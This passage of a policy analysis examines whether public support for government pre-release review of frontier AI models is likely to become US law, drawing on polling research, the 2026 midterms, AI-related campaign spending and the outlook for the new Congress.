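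Sacks has also complained that safety rules help large companies. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it wanted rules its smaller competitors couldn't afford. This could happen in principle, because a company with thousands of employees can handle a review more easily than a start-up can. Republican Representative Scott Franklin answered this concern about the original FRONTIER Act by saying that it focused on the handful of companies developing the most advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that its requirements varied with the size of the developer. That would protect most small firms today, but it might not if they could soon build models that match this year's best, since a law would then have to cover them or leave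 dangerous models unreviewed.

Critics of government control, whose complaint AIPI included in question 12, worry more about who decides than about how long a review takes. They fear that an administration could use a vague safety standard to punish a company it dislikes or to press for changes in what a chatbot tells people about politics. The June 12 directive gives some support to this worry because, according to Anthropic, it did not specify the national security concerns behind it.

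Review could also raise a free speech problem that drug approval doesn't, especially for developers who publish their models. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that made him get a license before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules unconstitutionally restrained speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer could challenge an AI licensing law on similar grounds.

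A law could address both concerns by limiting the reviewers. Congress could confine them to a few dangerous abilities, such as help with bioweapons, and make them give reasons, meet a deadline and defend a refusal in court. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it lacked such safeguards, so a review that had them would be more likely to survive a court challenge. Anthropic wants much the same limits. However, they would be hard to combine with the NSA's classified tests, because a company can't easily contest a result without knowing how the government reached it.

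Sharing models with the government also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could become a target for attackers. The June order calls for confidentiality and protection against insiders. Reviewers could reduce the risk further by testing models on the companies' own computers, which the SAFE AI Act's evaluators inside companies could presumably do.

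Few people know how to test these models, and AI companies employ many of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a review before release can be binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every major new model. With too few testers, models would have to wait for review under the MONITOR Act. Under a system where companies may proceed unless the government objects, some models would be released without anyone having properly checked them.

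In a statement reproduced in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, Trahan said that the federal government "cannot verify every AI model itself, nor should it try", and should accredit private organizations to test models inside the companies and call in regulators when they find problems. The Institute for Security and Technology is less sure about private testing. With only about five leading developers, it writes, government testing might be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. Private testers could pay better salaries, but might depend on those same five companies for most of their income.

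## Whether public support leads to law

Americans often don't get policies that most of them say they want. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. When about 80% of the public favored a change, it happened 43% of the time. When only a narrow majority favored it, it happened about 30% of the time. In question 15, about 77% of those who picked a side chose review, so by that record a review law would have somewhat less than an even chance of passing.

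That is only a rough starting point, since the record is old and covers everything from taxes to foreign policy. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) gives a better idea of which popular policies become law. It compared 39 state policies with opinion in each state and found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on issues that got a lot of public attention.

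### Popular measures that failed

In January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 26 people at an elementary school in Connecticut, Gallup found that 91% of Americans would vote for background checks on all gun sales. That April, a narrower bill got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Pew Research Center then found that 47% of Americans were disappointed or angry about the defeat, while 39% were relieved or happy. If both polls were right, about three in ten Americans supported background checks in principle but were glad the bill failed.

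In November 2016, Maine voted on a similar question, whether to require background checks for more gun buyers. National polls at the time put support for background checks above 80%, but Maine's measure failed with 48% of the vote. Nevada's passed with just over 50%. Gun ownership is more common in Maine than in most states, which explains part of the gap between the polls and the vote there. Supporters outspent opponents, so money doesn't explain it. Opponents had warned that people could break the law by lending a hunting rifle to a friend, which the national polls didn't mention.

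Campaign spending probably mattered more in California. In September 2012, a USC Dornsife/Los Angeles Times poll found 61% in favor of requiring labels on genetically modified food and 25% against. Food and seed companies then funded a campaign warning that labels would raise grocery bills. It spent roughly $46 million, about five times as much as supporters did. The labeling measure lost in November with under 49% of the vote.

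Opponents of AI review could campaign in the same way. They could agree that AI should be safe but attack the length of the delay or the choice of agency, both of which AIPI left open in question 15. They might not need to change voters' minds, since one official can stop a popular bill, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047.

### How much voters care about AI

Legislators risk little by voting against a popular policy if few people will remember the vote on election day. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI ranked last among 13 issues in a September 2026 poll on what 1,502 registered voters cared about. The poll's sponsor had no obvious reason to make AI look unimportant, since it was a new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who wants stricter AI rules.

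Other pollsters got very different results depending on how they asked:

| Pollster | Date | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | After the election | What drove your vote? | AI 1%, the lowest of the options |
| NBC News | October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centers 3% |
| Gallup | October 1–19 | Extremely important to your vote for Congress | Data-center construction 30% |
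| AP-NORC | October 8–12 | Among the most important issues in your vote | AI 35% |
| NBC News exit poll | November | A crucial or major factor in your vote | AI and data centers 56% |

Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports the Cygnal figure, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports NBC's October result. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) covers the Gallup and AP-NORC polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% named the economy and 64% the war with Iran. AI was well behind both, even though respondents could name more than one issue.

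These results are consistent because many people cared somewhat about AI, but hardly anyone considered it the most important issue. A small group can still decide a close race if its members switch parties over the issue, but few of these voters were thinking about tests of advanced models. Three of the five questions were at least partly about data centers, and nobody asked how much pre-release review mattered.

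In AIPI's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't mean they planned to base their vote on it. So far their forecast looks sound. Reason points out that 3% is a small minority, but that nobody would have named data centers as their top issue in 2024.

AI may also influence votes that pollsters attribute to other issues. According to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, the Democratic pollster Blue Rose found that voters see AI and the rising cost of living as "one unified threat". But politicians could respond to that worry by making data centers pay for their own electricity, without ever passing a law on testing models.

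### Doubts about the government

In mid-May 2026, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults. Two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). Most Democrats and independents were doubtful, while Republicans were divided.

If the same were true of AIPI's respondents, at least a third of them would have chosen review while doubting that government policy would work. Someone who expects the government to fail because it has no power to make companies submit their models might want a law for that reason. But someone who thinks officials are incompetent or corrupt might turn against review once opponents describe who would run it.

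Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Eight in ten wanted a careful approach to AI, and two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. Respondents could pick only one overseer, and the poll predates Claude Mythos, so it probably overstates the disagreement. When Fox let voters give responsibility to several bodies in May, 85% included the federal government.

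Congress can write a review law, but the executive branch would have to carry it out, and until January 2029 that means officials who answer to Trump. Even Democrats in Congress who want review may hesitate to let his administration decide which companies can release their models.

### AI in the midterm campaigns

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients. Data centers got much of the attention. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, whom he had called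 "the face of data centers."

Observers disagree about how much this helped. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) seems to support the first view. The magazine had rated every member of Congress on AI, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost were "boosters". But the article doesn't give the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would have been too, whatever voters thought of AI.

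The exit polls fit Hashim's view better. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Reason adds that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republican candidates also turning against data centers, which left Democrats with little to attack. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue.

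When voters could decide on data centers directly, party loyalty mattered much less. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other projects. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

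Opposition to data centers therefore carried over from polls to the ballot, unlike support for background checks in Maine. That is encouraging for supporters of AI regulation, but model review would be harder to win by popular vote. Residents can picture a data center near their homes, and voting against one keeps things as they are, whereas review would be a new policy. The United States also has no national referendum, so a federal law has to go through Congress.

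### What the campaign groups spent and won

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than a large public whose members each have little to gain. AI companies and their investors are such a group. Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict regulation, announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025.

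*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in 2026 spending by campaign groups focused on AI. Groups that wanted stricter rules or attacked the industry's influence outspent the industry's side, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

| Network | Main backers | General-election record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
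| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit | Its four Democrats won; four of its five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors; its leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign | All six candidates it opposed lost |

The last two groups' record of eleven out of eleven is less impressive than it looks. It counts Husted twice because both groups opposed him, and nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the broader swing to Democrats.

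Public First's results show the wave more clearly, because it supported candidates from both parties who favored AI safety. The Democrats it supported won, and nearly all the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, it backed the Republican, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future. A candidate's party predicted these results better than which side of the AI debate backed the candidate.

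The election shows that $27.9 million wasn't enough to protect the industry's preferred candidates in a bad year for Republicans, but it doesn't prove that voters punish opponents of AI regulation. Leading the Future might do better in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. It had earlier targeted Bores, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress, but with nine candidates in the race, nobody can be sure its spending caused his loss.

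The network still has more than $20 million and plans to compete in 2028. Companies can also lobby over the details of a bill after the public has stopped paying attention. At a Newsweek event described by Mills, Nick Penniman, head of the political reform group Issue One, summed up the industry's message as "You can regulate us" but "Don't really do too much."

Olson's theory also partly fits the supporters of regulation. They would have been much weaker without money from Anthropic, a large AI company with its own interest in which rules Congress writes. A voter who chose review in AIPI's poll and a company that wants particular safety rules may agree in principle but disagree about what the law should say.

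### What the new Congress can do

When Democrats take control on January 3, 2027, they can begin investigations without Republican votes. WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda and lawmakers to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how companies test models before release. They may also ask what testing CAISI still does and whether it has kept its independence, now that the administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

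Morrison Foerster likewise expects AI and data centers to feature prominently in congressional oversight, in *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). The incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee issued the statement "Lawyer up" on election night.

Hearings can produce evidence for a review law, but they also take up time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists subjects from surveillance to Elon Musk's companies, and quotes Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia. Voters have other priorities too. In an October poll described in *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026), supporters of both parties wanted Congress to focus on the cost of living and ending the war.

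A law also needs more votes than an investigation. By WilmerHale's count in mid-November, Democrats had at least 55 Senate seats and 256 House seats. They would need up to five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house, including up to 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives.

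Hashim nevertheless predicts that Congress will pass a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models in the first few months of 2027. He argues that the defeat will make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, that the industry's campaign groups now look less frightening, and that AI companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president after 2028. He thinks Trump might sign such a bill.

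The prediction about Congress seems more plausible than the one about the president. Trump has signed only voluntary measures, and he hesitated over the first. A serious accident or pressure from his own voters could change his mind, but the election alone may not.

Social media offers a discouraging precedent. Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer, whose argument Newsroom America summarizes, points out that years of debate after the 2016 election never led Congress to meaningfully regulate the platforms. Judges and juries did most of the regulating instead. States may act first on AI. Their lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, some of which would have required safety tests, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*.

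### Whether officials used AIPI's poll

The June poll's influence on lawmakers and officials is unknown. It can't have affected the June 2 order, which came first. Later measures, such as the FRONTIER Act in July and the September agreement, had many other possible causes. AIPI's claims about its influence in Congress concern its work as a whole.

Polls can change how legislators vote under the right conditions. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 New Mexicans about a spending proposal. They sent a randomly chosen half of the state legislators they studied the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

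AIPI's poll couldn't show a member of Congress what their district thinks, because its 1,007 respondents averaged only about two per House district. The Program for Public Consultation's surveys of 28 competitive districts are much closer to what Butler and Nickerson sent legislators, but those surveys were about a federal AI agency, not pre-release review.

*Politicians Don't Pander* (Jacobs and Shapiro, 2000) argues that presidents and members of Congress often decide on a policy first and then study public opinion to find the most persuasive way to present it. A lawmaker who quoted the 68% in a speech might therefore have supported review already. To show that the poll had changed a lawmaker's position, researchers would need to know what the lawmaker thought before seeing it.
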